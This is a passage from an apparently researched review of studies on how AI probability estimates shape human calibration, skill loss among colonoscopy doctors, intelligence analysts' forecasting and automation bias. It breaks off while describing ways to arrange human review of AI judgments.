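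Overstated confidence might help people who give AI too little weight. Suppose half of all patients have a disease, and a doctor gives the AI's evidence half the weight it deserves in log-odds. Doubling the AI's log-odds would cancel this error, but the doctor would then see 94% instead of 80%. Nizri and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI overstated its confidence. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, however, people benefited less from the AI when it was overconfident. That AI was only about 5 points more accurate than people working alone, so they had less to gain from following it more often.

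The best probability to show also depends on whether the aim is to improve the current decision or to teach. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, novices became better calibrated after seeing an AI that understated its confidence, but not after seeing well-calibrated probabilities from the same AI.

### Learning what an AI's confidence means

If people can learn to correct for an AI's miscalibration themselves, the exact probability shown matters less. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 Prolific participants. In each of 50 trials, participants watched moving coloured dots for a second, then saw which colour the AI thought was most common and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours were equally common, so only the AI's confidence could help participants judge whether it was right.

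The AI was right half the time, and the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of its confidence.

| AI's confidence | Best rule | Accuracy in trials 1–10 | Accuracy in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Trust it above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Trust it above about 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Trust it above about 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Trust it below 50% | 42% | 69% |

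By the end, people with the overconfident and underconfident versions did as well as those with the standard one. To describe what they had learned, the researchers fitted a straight line in log-odds:

perceived log-odds that the AI is right = b + w × (log-odds of the displayed confidence)

Here b is a person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. In the overconfident group, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9. A typical participant at first treated a displayed 50% as a 65% chance that the AI was right, and by the end as a 13% chance. w rose from roughly 0.5 to nearly 3, so participants also distinguished more sharply between high and low confidence by the end.

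This task was much easier than interpreting a real AI. The AI's confidence separated its right and wrong answers so well that someone who used it perfectly would have been right 97% of the time. Even the standard version was not calibrated, since the AI was right about 96% of the time when it displayed 60% confidence. Participants only had to learn a cut-off rather than the meaning of each number. They had no opinion of their own to combine with the AI's, and they received immediate feedback, which a radiologist may get late or never.

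The experiment may help explain why Li and colleagues' feedback was not enough. Their participants had only ten practice questions, and the participants in this experiment still averaged only slightly better than chance after ten trials with the overconfident AI.

The reversed version was harder to learn. Although participants improved on average, 44% of them were still right at most 60% of the time in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. This supports Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's assumption that people use monotone rules. In examples like theirs, lower AI confidence deserves more trust for some patients but not for others. A doctor is unlikely to discover this if many people fail to learn a reversal that applies to every case, even with immediate feedback.

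## Whether unaided judgment gets worse after AI use

Experts who are used to an AI sometimes have to work without it, perhaps because the system is down or does not cover the case. By then, their judgment could have worsened in several ways. A radiologist could lose skill and miss cancers they would once have found. They could lose calibration and feel 90% sure of answers that are right 75% of the time, even if they find as many cancers as before. They could also lose independence and start making the AI's mistakes, such as overlooking the same kind of tumour, which would make them of little use to a hospital that wants a second opinion.

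### Confidence that moved toward the AI's

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, measured people's calibration before, during and after AI use. Their 270 participants, US adults from an online recruitment site, used eight facts about a person, such as age, occupation and years of education, to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. For each answer, they gave the probability, from 51% to 100%, that it was right. They answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI and then another 40 alone.

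The AI was well calibrated, as it was right on 80% of the questions in the middle stage and its average confidence was 80.4%. Participants always gave their own answer and confidence before they saw the AI's answer to the same question, so even in the middle stage the AI could affect their confidence only through what they had seen on earlier questions.

Most participants were less confident than the AI. The gap between their average confidence and the AI's narrowed in the middle stage, and about 70% of that change remained in the last stage, when the AI was gone. They were still more confident than at the start, but their accuracy without help, which averaged 64%, did not detectably change.

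For example, a participant who is right 64% of the time and 72% confident is overconfident by 8 percentage points. If working with the AI raises their confidence to 76% but leaves their accuracy unchanged, the gap grows to 12 points, even though the AI's confidence was accurate.

Earlier experiments found that when two people make decisions together, their confidence levels converge and stay close afterwards. Li and colleagues think people imitate an AI in the same way. The effect did not detectably depend on whether the AI advised participants, shared the decision with them or made it while they watched. Participants may also have reasoned that if an AI could be 80% sure of its answers, the questions must be easier than they had thought.

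Half of the participants learned after every question whether they had been right. In the middle stage, their confidence moved about 60% as far toward the AI's as the other participants' did, and the change that remained in the last stage was small enough to be due to chance. Feedback probably helped because it reminded people how often they were wrong.

Li and colleagues conclude that calibration worsened for most participants. In the last stage, 194 of the 270 were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, and those whose confidence was closer to the AI's were worse calibrated. But arithmetic nearly guarantees this correlation, because if two overconfident people are equally accurate, the more confident one has the larger calibration error. The researchers also report that more accurate participants were slightly more confident in the first stage (a correlation of 0.17) but not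 in the last (0.03). They did not test whether chance could explain the drop.

The experiment also lacked a group that never saw an AI. People may simply grow more confident over 120 questions of the same kind. Li and colleagues reply that some participants who started out more confident than the AI became less confident, which growing confidence cannot explain. But people whose average confidence is unusually high the first time tend to give a lower average the next time, even without an AI.

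Participants took the unaided test right after the AI stage, in a session meant to last about 30 minutes. They could earn bonuses for accurate answers but not for accurate confidence, so they had little reason to think hard about how sure they were.

### A cautious AI that improved calibration

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* reports the opposite effect in 300 novices who judged images of white blood cells. They all saw predictions from the same AI, which was right about 94% of the time, but the researchers displayed its output in three ways.

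One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. Its developers had trained it to predict people's probability judgments, so it expressed roughly as much doubt as people do. Another group saw probabilities recalibrated to match the AI's accuracy. These were much more extreme, at most 10% or at least 90% for over four fifths of the cells. The third group saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

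The table compares the novices' judgments before they used the AI with their judgments in the final test, which they took without it. Lower reliability figures are better, and a slope closer to 1 means less over-extremity.

| | Cautious probabilities | Recalibrated probabilities | Category only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the AI's own output | 0.036 | 0.005 | – |
| Novices' reliability before AI | 0.063 | 0.062 | 0.067 |
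| Novices' reliability after AI | 0.041 | About the same | About the same |
| Slope before AI | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Slope after AI | 0.55 | About the same | 0.33 |
| Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

Only the cautious display improved calibration. When novices who had seen it gave a 90% probability that a cell was a blast, they were right about 77% of the time, up from 66%. They were still overconfident, but much less so.

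The group with the cautious display did not become noticeably better than the other groups at telling the cells apart. Its resolution rose by 0.010, but the researchers could not distinguish this from the changes in the other groups. Accuracy rose by similar amounts in all three groups, probably through practice.

A novice can become less over-extreme by moving every answer toward 50%, or by learning which cells are hard to judge and expressing more doubt about those. For example, a novice who used to say 95% for one cell and 80% for another, and now says 85% and 70%, has become more cautious without learning which cells are hard to judge.

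To find out which had happened, the researchers statistically corrected for over-extremity in the judgments each person made before and after AI use. This correction cancels any uniform pull toward 50%, so the corrected judgments improve only if the person has become better at separating the cells. They improved very slightly, and no more in the groups that saw probabilities than in the group that saw only categories. The novices seem to have learned to be less certain in general. The researchers had not planned this analysis and judged the result from a graph, but it agrees with the accuracy and resolution figures.

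The recalibrated display may not have taught calibration because it came so close to giving the right answer. A perfectly accurate and calibrated AI would display only 0% and 100%, which is the same as telling people the outcome. Earlier studies found that this kind of feedback does not improve calibration. The novices here had already received such feedback for 100 cells before they used the AI, and their judgments were still far too extreme.

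### Why the two results are compatible

In both experiments, people appear to have picked up the general level of certainty that the AI displayed. Whether this helps depends on how certain they were before and how certain they should have been. Li and colleagues describe four possibilities, and the table shows how many of their participants fell into each group in the last stage.

| | AI is more confident than the person | AI is less confident than the person |
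|---|---|---|
| Overconfident person | Calibration gets worse (194) | Calibration improves (29) |
| Underconfident person | Calibration improves at first (47) | Calibration gets worse (0) |

Most of the people judging incomes were in the top left cell. The novices who saw the cautious display were mainly in the top right, because their judgments were over-extreme and the AI's were less extreme. An underconfident person who moves toward a more confident AI becomes better calibrated only until their confidence matches their accuracy. If they move further, they become overconfident.

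The explanation fits less well for the novices who saw recalibrated probabilities. Those probabilities were more extreme than the novices' own estimates, so their estimates should have become more extreme, but they barely changed. Perhaps the feedback from the first phase protected them, as it seems to have protected some of Li and colleagues' participants. The bonus for a good Brier score in the final test may also have discouraged extreme answers.

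Neither experiment tested experts. If a well-calibrated doctor adopted the cautious display's level of certainty, as the novices did, the doctor would probably become too hesitant. A well-calibrated doctor who adopted the justified confidence of a more accurate AI would become overconfident. But doctors with years of experience may know better how often they are right than someone who first saw the task half an hour earlier. It is also unknown whether the novices' improvement lasted beyond the hour-long session.

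People might also become overconfident by taking credit for what the AI did. Ballotti (2026), in *AI Assistance and Metacognitive Calibration*, tested this with students who watched a statistics lecture and then practised with constant AI access, delayed access or none. Before a test without AI, students who had constant access predicted lower scores for themselves than those who had practised without it. The dissertation found no sign of the overconfidence reported in earlier research. Its abstract is inconsistent about learning, reporting both a small benefit from practice with AI and worse performance on the test.

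### Whether people keep an AI's errors

The white-blood-cell experiment gives little information about whether novices' judgments became less independent of the AI's. The AI was right 94% of the time, so it had few errors to pass on, and the researchers did not report whether novices later misjudged the same cells as the AI. They did find that novices did not learn to be less confident about the particular cells on which the AI was less confident. This suggests that a general level of certainty passes from an AI to a person more easily than detailed patterns of judgment do.

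People may adopt an AI's errors more easily when the errors are consistent. In *Humans Inherit Artificial Intelligence Biases*, Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute (2023) gave people a medical-themed classification task, some of them with help from an AI that made systematic errors. Those participants made the same errors when they later did the task without the AI. They were not doctors and had no training or experience that might have helped them recognize the AI's errors.

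### Colonoscopies before and after AI arrived

The best-known evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems help by marking possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A fall in this rate would suggest a loss of skill or attention, but it would not show whether doctors had become worse calibrated, because the rate does not measure probability judgments.

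Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies at four Polish clinics in the three months before and the three months after the clinics introduced AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been in practice for an average of almost 28 years. After its introduction, the AI was on some days and off others, and the researchers looked mainly at examinations done without it.

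In these examinations, the detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The data are consistent with a fall of between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The result held when the researchers accounted for the patients' age and sex, and only four doctors found adenomas more often than before.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen while an AI marked growths. However, those doctors were using the AI at the time, so the experiment does not show that they also searched less when the AI was off.

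The fall was limited to less dangerous growths. Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per examination in both periods, and cancer in six patients before and eight after. With numbers this small, a real change in the detection of serious growths could have gone unnoticed.

### Other explanations for the fall

The clinics became much busier at the same time. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme, and the clinics used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told Science Media Centre España that tiredness or lack of time could therefore have lowered the detection rate.

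The patients may have changed too. Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist at Stanford, considers this a major concern in the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The researchers adjusted for the differences they had measured, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination. They also did not know how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how many growths the doctors find.

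Chance may also have exaggerated the result. Detection fell most at the clinic where it had been highest, from 39.7% to 27.6%, and by much less at the two clinics where it had been lowest. Some of the high initial rates could have been due to luck and would have fallen even without AI.

The examinations with AI provide another reason for doubt. In an earlier trial, the same device raised detection by about a fifth. If the doctors' skills and patients had stayed the same, detection with AI should have been around 34%, but it was 25.3%. Budzyń and colleagues could argue that the AI made up for only part of the skill doctors had lost. But more hurried examinations, or patients with fewer adenomas, would also have lowered detection both with and without AI.

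Even if AI caused the fall, doctors may not have lost ability. In a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe a possible "skill reallocation". A doctor who can rely on an AI to spot growths may practise that less and pay more attention to exposing the whole surface of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They argue that this becomes unsafe only when a hospital fails to preserve the skills that doctors need without AI. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as a source of hypotheses for better trials to test.

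### What happened when doctors lost access to AI

The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, so that study does not show what happens when doctors stop using it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested this at three Norwegian clinics. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

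| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate after the AI was removed differed detectably from its original rate. For the experienced doctors, a fall as large as the Polish one is unlikely given the data, but a fall from 28% to about 23% remains possible. Some individual doctors' rates rose and others fell.

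In the last phase, the experienced doctors performed their unaided examinations an average of about four months after those with AI, and the other doctors about six months after. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland was real but appeared only while doctors used AI regularly and faded once they stopped. The averages for the whole phase could hide a drop in the first few days or weeks, which is when a sudden system failure would affect a hospital.

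The two studies' results could also differ for reasons unrelated to timing. In the Norwegian study, practice may have masked a loss of skill among the less experienced doctors, who had been in the study for almost two years by the last phase and would normally have improved. Some of them also performed very few examinations in that phase. The experienced doctors had not benefited from the AI, and if they had largely ignored it, they had little opportunity to become dependent on it. The researchers also left out growths smaller than 5 mm, so they could not have detected a loss of skill that affected only those.

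Other studies of regular AI use have not found the decline in unaided detection seen in the Polish study. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed a Japanese centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Among 4,712 matched patients, detection without AI did not decline over time, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. Three years is long enough for a lasting loss of skill to appear, but doctors also gain experience over that time, which could hide such a loss.

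*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, questions whether counting adenomas is the right test. Without AI, doctors in the study found invasive cancer more than twice as often as they did with it, and also found more of the larger adenomas. The letter suggests that AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. If so, doctors could keep a high detection rate while getting worse at finding serious growths. But such a large difference in cancers could also mean that the two patient groups were less similar than the matching implied.

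Diagnosis is closer than detection to the probability judgments studied elsewhere. *Upskilling of optical diagnosis performance over time with computer assisted diagnosis use* (Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,855 diagnoses, made by 30 doctors in Montreal over more than four years, with laboratory results. The doctors had identified the type of each growth by looking at it. The odds of a correct diagnosis rose by 3.4% a month when doctors used AI and by 1.1% a month when they did not, though the smaller increase could be due to chance.

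The researchers conclude that AI may improve doctors' skills, but doctors improved only when they had its help. They may have learned when to trust the AI without becoming better at diagnosis themselves. The unaided results show no decline, but they include 12 doctors who never used the AI in the study, so it could not have reduced their skill.

Trainees might respond differently, because they have not yet formed habits of their own. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies. However, the study compared only six doctors, too few to separate the effect of the training from differences in talent.

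### Weather forecasters and their computer guidance

Weather forecasters have used computer advice for much longer than doctors have, and they state probabilities. In the 1970s the US National Weather Service began giving its forecasters a statistical estimate of the chance of rain, which they could consult before issuing their own. In 1977 the meteorologist Leonard Snellman warned of "meteorological cancer", by which he meant the danger that forecasters who merely passed on such guidance would lose their skills.

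In the same year, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler reported that American forecasters, who had computer guidance, gave well-calibrated probabilities of rain. Experts can therefore be well calibrated while they have such guidance, but this result does not show how well the forecasters would have done if they had lost it.

Forecasters also find out within a day or two whether it rained, which probably helps keep them calibrated. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma may not find out for years, if at all.

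## Whether the findings hold for intelligence analysts

Intelligence analysts estimate the chances of events such as coups and invasions, but few see a record of how often they were right. Most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021). Experiments on AI advice have mostly tested doctors, students and online participants, and analysts' work differs from theirs in ways that could change the results.

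### Rare events, official wording and secret evidence

Many of the events that worry governments most are rare. Suppose that 1% of countries have a coup in a given year, and that an AI gives a warning before 80% of coups but also in 5% of the years when a country has no coup. A warning is 16 times as likely before a coup as in a year without one, yet the probability of a coup after a warning is only 14%. An agency watching 50 countries would get about three warnings a year and see about one coup every two years, so it would need decades to learn from experience how often a coup follows a warning.

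Analysts also usually express probabilities in words. In 1961, US military planners who privately put the odds of a successful invasion of Cuba at 30% told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took as encouragement. A US directive, ICD 203, now ties words to ranges, such as 1% to 5% for "almost no chance", 5% to 20% for "very unlikely", and 55% to 80% for "likely". After the coup warning above, an analyst should move from "almost no chance" to "very unlikely", but a reader might think the analyst had ignored the AI.

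Like yes/no decisions, these ranges can hide the effect of AI advice. An analyst who moves from 57% to 78% after seeing an AI's estimate will write "likely" both times. British analysts also separately rate how strong the basis for a judgment is, according to the UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment*. An analyst could therefore raise this rating after an AI agrees with them, without changing the stated likelihood.

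How much an AI's estimate should count depends partly on whether the AI has seen the analyst's secret evidence. If the AI has read only public news and the analyst has an intercepted message, their evidence overlaps less than when a radiologist and an AI read the same X-ray, and both estimates deserve weight. If the AI has read the same classified reports as the analyst, its agreement adds little. IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) quotes an official finding that one fabricator, code-named Curveball, supplied "virtually all" of the US intelligence on Iraq's alleged mobile biological weapons facilities. An AI that summarised many reports based on Curveball's claims would have seemed to confirm those claims. Danish physicians counted a urine test twice even though researchers had told them that the AI used it, and an analyst may not even know which reports an AI has used.

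### How well calibrated analysts are without AI

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 Canadian government analysts made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability in the internal version of their reports. Two outside experts later judged whether the events had happened.

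The forecasts were very good, with about 94% on the correct side of 50% and a Brier score of 0.074 (reliability 0.016, resolution 0.182, uncertainty 0.240). The typical gap between the stated probability and how often the events happened was about 13 percentage points, mainly because the analysts were underconfident. Mandel and Barnes reduced the gap to about 5 points with a correction that changed the analysts' 75% to 90% and their 25% to 10%. But they fitted and tested the correction on the same forecasts, so it might work less well on new ones.

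The analysts were most underconfident on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that people who must defend their forecasts to sceptical managers and officials learn to be cautious.

But managers reviewed the forecasts and colleagues often contributed, so they were not purely individual judgments. Individual officials may be less cautious, since *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) describes overconfidence among about 2,000 national security officials. The Canadian study also left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were ambiguous, though including them with partial scores raised the Brier score only to 0.090.

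The study doesn't show how well analysts predict rare events either. Its uncertainty of 0.240 means that the forecast outcomes occurred about 40% or 60% of the time. In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) warned against "apple-orange comparisons" between these analysts and the political experts in Tetlock's earlier research, who had done much worse.

Other studies support the Canadian result. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up, converted the wording of 2,013 forecasts into numbers. It again found very good calibration with some underconfidence, and no sign that easy topics explained the result. MITRE, an American research organisation, found forecasts in intelligence products "reasonably calibrated".

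Participants in most experiments were overconfident. If analysts are underconfident, AI advice could affect their calibration differently. If an AI had agreed with a Canadian analyst's 75% forecast and led the analyst to raise it to 90%, calibration would probably have improved. The hedged probabilities that language models tend to give would have made it worse.

### National security professionals who discounted advice

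The closest experiment to an analyst receiving a probability from an AI is one by Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*. They compared 70 US national security professionals, mostly government employees and contractors, with 301 online workers. Participants estimated a person's weight from a photo and gave probabilities for three events:

- Tesla delivering more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016
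- a North American or EU government imposing sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage before the end of 2016
- the UK formally starting to leave the EU before July 2017

After making their own estimates, participants saw a second estimate and could revise theirs. Everyone saw the same numbers, but the researchers told some participants that the numbers came from an algorithm and others that they came from people. The numbers were in fact averages of the forecasts made in a forecasting tournament.

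The online workers gave more weight to the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from people. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, less than the roughly 30% that people typically give advice. The online workers' final probabilities were more accurate than the professionals' when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, and about as accurate when it was labeled as coming from people.

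Three events are too few to establish Logg and colleagues' conclusion that the professionals lost accuracy by ignoring the algorithm. The algorithm's advice was a 20% chance that Tesla would meet its delivery target, which it missed by about 5%. For the other two events, which both happened, the advice was 12% and 54%. The average squared error of the advice was 0.34, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Had Tesla delivered a few thousand more cars, the advice would have been wrong about that too, and the professionals might have seemed right to ignore it.

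The evidence that the professionals discounted the advice is stronger, because it doesn't depend on how the events turned out. The discounting resembles the automation neglect that economists found in doctors, but the professionals also discounted advice from people, so distrust of machines cannot fully explain it. They also knew nothing about the algorithm's record. Now that the best AI forecasters rival superforecasters, analysts who gave their advice so little weight could lose more accuracy, at least on questions where secret evidence adds little.

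Agencies may also neglect good forecasts for reasons unrelated to individual judgment. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed national security professionals about why US intelligence had not systematically used prediction markets and polls. The main barriers included bureaucratic politics and decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities.

### Who follows an AI's wrong answer

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 members of the public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

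People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. But these figures include switches to right answers as well as wrong ones, so a higher rate does not necessarily mean more overreliance. The estimate for the most knowledgeable and experienced people is also uncertain because few participants were near the top of the scale, and only 25 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

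In 2025 the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | West Point cadets | Young members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
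| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong, adjusted for skill and background | 8% | 18% |

The cadets were better at the task, while the comparison group did little better than guessing in practice and so had more reason to accept advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Cadets also switched almost twice as often when they read that their adviser had been tested extensively as when they read that testing was still under way, while the comparison group switched about as often in both cases. Military training may explain these differences, but so could the selection of cadets or the three years between the surveys.

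Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that training doesn't eliminate reluctance to follow an AI. This figure is probably misleading because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include those in which the AI agreed with a participant's first answer, so that keeping the answer counted as rejecting the advice.

Neither experiment had participants estimate a probability, and an aircraft's shape is much easier to check than a forecast about a foreign government. The experiments provide evidence about how soldiers might respond to a targeting aid, but little about how AI would affect an analyst's calibration.

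### What intelligence agencies have studied

Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, commissioned *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study of how analysts should report findings that rely on AI. The researchers interviewed or held focus groups with 30 people, mostly analysts and other officials. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials used the output of an imaginary AI to respond to a fictional threat to an election.

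The officials scrutinised the AI's findings much more than they normally would other intelligence, and wanted confirmation from sources they could interpret. They were more willing to believe that an AI could detect an event than that it could explain its cause. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave differently when they know researchers are watching. They also list anchoring on an early AI report as a risk, but did not test for it.

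Hughes and colleagues recommend that analysts summarise an AI's accuracy and past consistency in one "statistical confidence" rating, and use it when choosing their probability words and confidence ratings. This would spare ministers the technical detail. But an accuracy rating does not measure how much of the AI's evidence is already in the analyst's other reports. Seeking confirmation from a second source has the same weakness, because it adds no independent evidence if both sources rely on the same informant.

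In the United States, IARPA tested statistical forecasts on members of the public in its Hybrid Forecasting Competition. Its later *REASON* programme is meant to work like a grammar checker for analysts, pointing out weak reasoning in a draft and suggesting further evidence, including contrary evidence, without giving a probability. In 2023 IARPA planned to spend nearly four years on the technology and have an independent team test whether it improved analysts' reports.

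A tool that gives analysts no number to anchor on could still affect how certain they are. In one experiment, an AI's explanations made students surer of their answers to visual puzzles without making them more accurate. A tool that presented contrary evidence might make analysts less sure. A test that graded only the quality of reports would miss both effects.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) draws on a project that surveys how national security professionals view the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. These opinions don't show how an AI's estimate changes an analyst's probability judgment.

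### What carries over from medicine and forecasting

The finding most likely to apply to analysts is that people double-count evidence that both they and the AI have used. It appeared in both radiologists and primary care physicians, and analysts know even less about what an AI's estimate is based on. The arithmetic of base rates and overlapping evidence applies to any profession, but it only shows how much analysts should adjust their estimates and can't predict how much they will.

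The weights that researchers estimated for radiologists and pathologists don't apply to intelligence analysts, because they reflect particular systems, images and levels of trust. The direction of any change in calibration may not be the same either, because it depends on whether analysts start out overconfident or underconfident. Feedback kept some participants from copying an AI's confidence, but agencies that keep no record of outcomes can't provide it. The colonoscopy studies are weak evidence about whether analysts would lose skill, because spotting a growth on a screen has little in common with judging a government's intentions.

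An unclassified experiment could answer much of what remains unknown. Researchers could ask working or retired analysts to estimate the probabilities of foreign events whose outcomes should be known within a year. Each analyst would receive public articles, along with interviews with local experts commissioned to stand in for secret reports. The AI would also receive the interviews for a random half of the questions, and the analysts would be told whether it had them.

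The researchers would randomly assign analysts to work alone, to see the AI's probability before stating their own, or to see it afterwards. Everyone would give an exact percentage as well as the official wording. A manager would then review the forecast, so that researchers could score it before and after review. To turn verbal forecasts from ordinary reports into numbers for comparison, they could ask other analysts what probability the wording implies. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018) describes this method.

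The AI's estimate would contain less new information for analysts if the AI had read the interviews. If they moved equally far toward it whether or not it had, they would be ignoring the overlap. If analysts who saw the AI's estimate first ended up closer to it and less accurate, that would suggest harmful anchoring. Comparing stated probabilities with outcomes would show whether the AI had corrected the analysts' underconfidence or turned it into overconfidence.

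The experiment would have to be large. Suppose events rated at about 80% happened five percentage points more often in one group than in the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need roughly 1,000 independent forecasts at that level in each group. The 15 Canadian analysts took more than six years to produce 1,514 forecasts across all probability levels. Researchers could get outcomes immediately by using past events, but they would need an AI whose training data ended before those events and analysts who did not remember them.

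## How to arrange human oversight of AI judgments

Organisations often have a person check an AI's answer before anyone acts on it. The check makes decisions safer only if the person knows or notices something the AI doesn't. A person who sees the AI's answer before forming their own may move toward it and judge less independently.

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes/no questions and gets 100 wrong. A doctor working alone gets 20% wrong, and their errors are unrelated. If the doctor answers without seeing the AI's answers, the two will disagree on 80 of the AI's 100 errors. If the doctor sees the AI's answers first and adopts them in half the cases where the two would have disagreed, the two will disagree on only 40 of those errors.

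The doctor working alone would also disagree with the AI on 180 questions that the AI got right. The AI would therefore be wrong in only 31% of their disagreements, and always using the doctor's answer would lower accuracy from 90% to 80%. An organisation needs both a way to keep the doctor's judgment independent and a good rule for settling disagreements.

### Assigning each case to a person or the AI

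One option is to have only the person or only the AI judge each case. Agarwal and colleagues used the results of their radiology experiment to calculate how a hospital should divide the work. For each level of the AI's prediction, they compared the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with AI, and chose the option with the lowest total cost. The total included the cost of wrong decisions and of the radiologist's time, at $10 per patient. They did not know what a missed diagnosis costs, so they tried a wide range of values.

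For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case alone if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should take more cases, but never more than 51%, and read most of those without AI. Results were similar for other conditions.

Assisted radiologists got so few cases because the AI alone usually did better on the cases where its predictions helped radiologists. When the AI was uncertain, unaided radiologists did best. Assistance didn't save time either. Compared with having unaided radiologists read every case, the most accurate division of cases reduced the harm from wrong decisions and saved about $4.90 per patient.

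The calculation covers one condition at a time, although a radiologist checks an X-ray for many. Radiologists who know they receive only the uncertain cases might also read them differently. Nobody reviews the cases the AI decides alone, so a hospital would need to check a sample of them to notice a new kind of error.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar division of work at Google DeepMind. An AI searched the web to judge whether sentences written by another AI were accurate. The researchers also had 475 people from Prolific judge the sentences without help, and took the majority view on each. They then let people decide only the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower.

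| | All 1,918 sentences | 280 low-confidence sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone (majority view) | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people deciding low-confidence sentences | 89.3% | 71.3% |

The people were less accurate than the AI overall but still improved the result, because the AI's confidence showed where it was likely to be wrong. The researchers picked the 62% cut-off after seeing which values worked best, though a range of cut-offs beat the AI alone. This arrangement doesn't catch errors the AI makes with high confidence, because people never see those sentences.

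Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind the radiology experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argue for separating the roles of radiologists and AI more generally. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes their three models:

- The AI prepares the patient's background from medical records, and the radiologist then interprets the image.
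- The radiologist interprets the image first, and the AI then drafts the report.
- The hospital assigns some cases to the AI, some to a radiologist and the rest to both.

The first two models divide the work within each case, so the radiologist can interpret the image without seeing an AI's diagnosis. But an AI that prepares the background could influence the radiologist by leaving out information. Rajpurkar and Topol present the models as proposals and call for hospitals to test them in pilot programmes.

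### Combining independent judgments

An organisation can also have a person and an AI judge every case separately. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, propose a simple rule for yes/no decisions:

1. A person and the AI each decide without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
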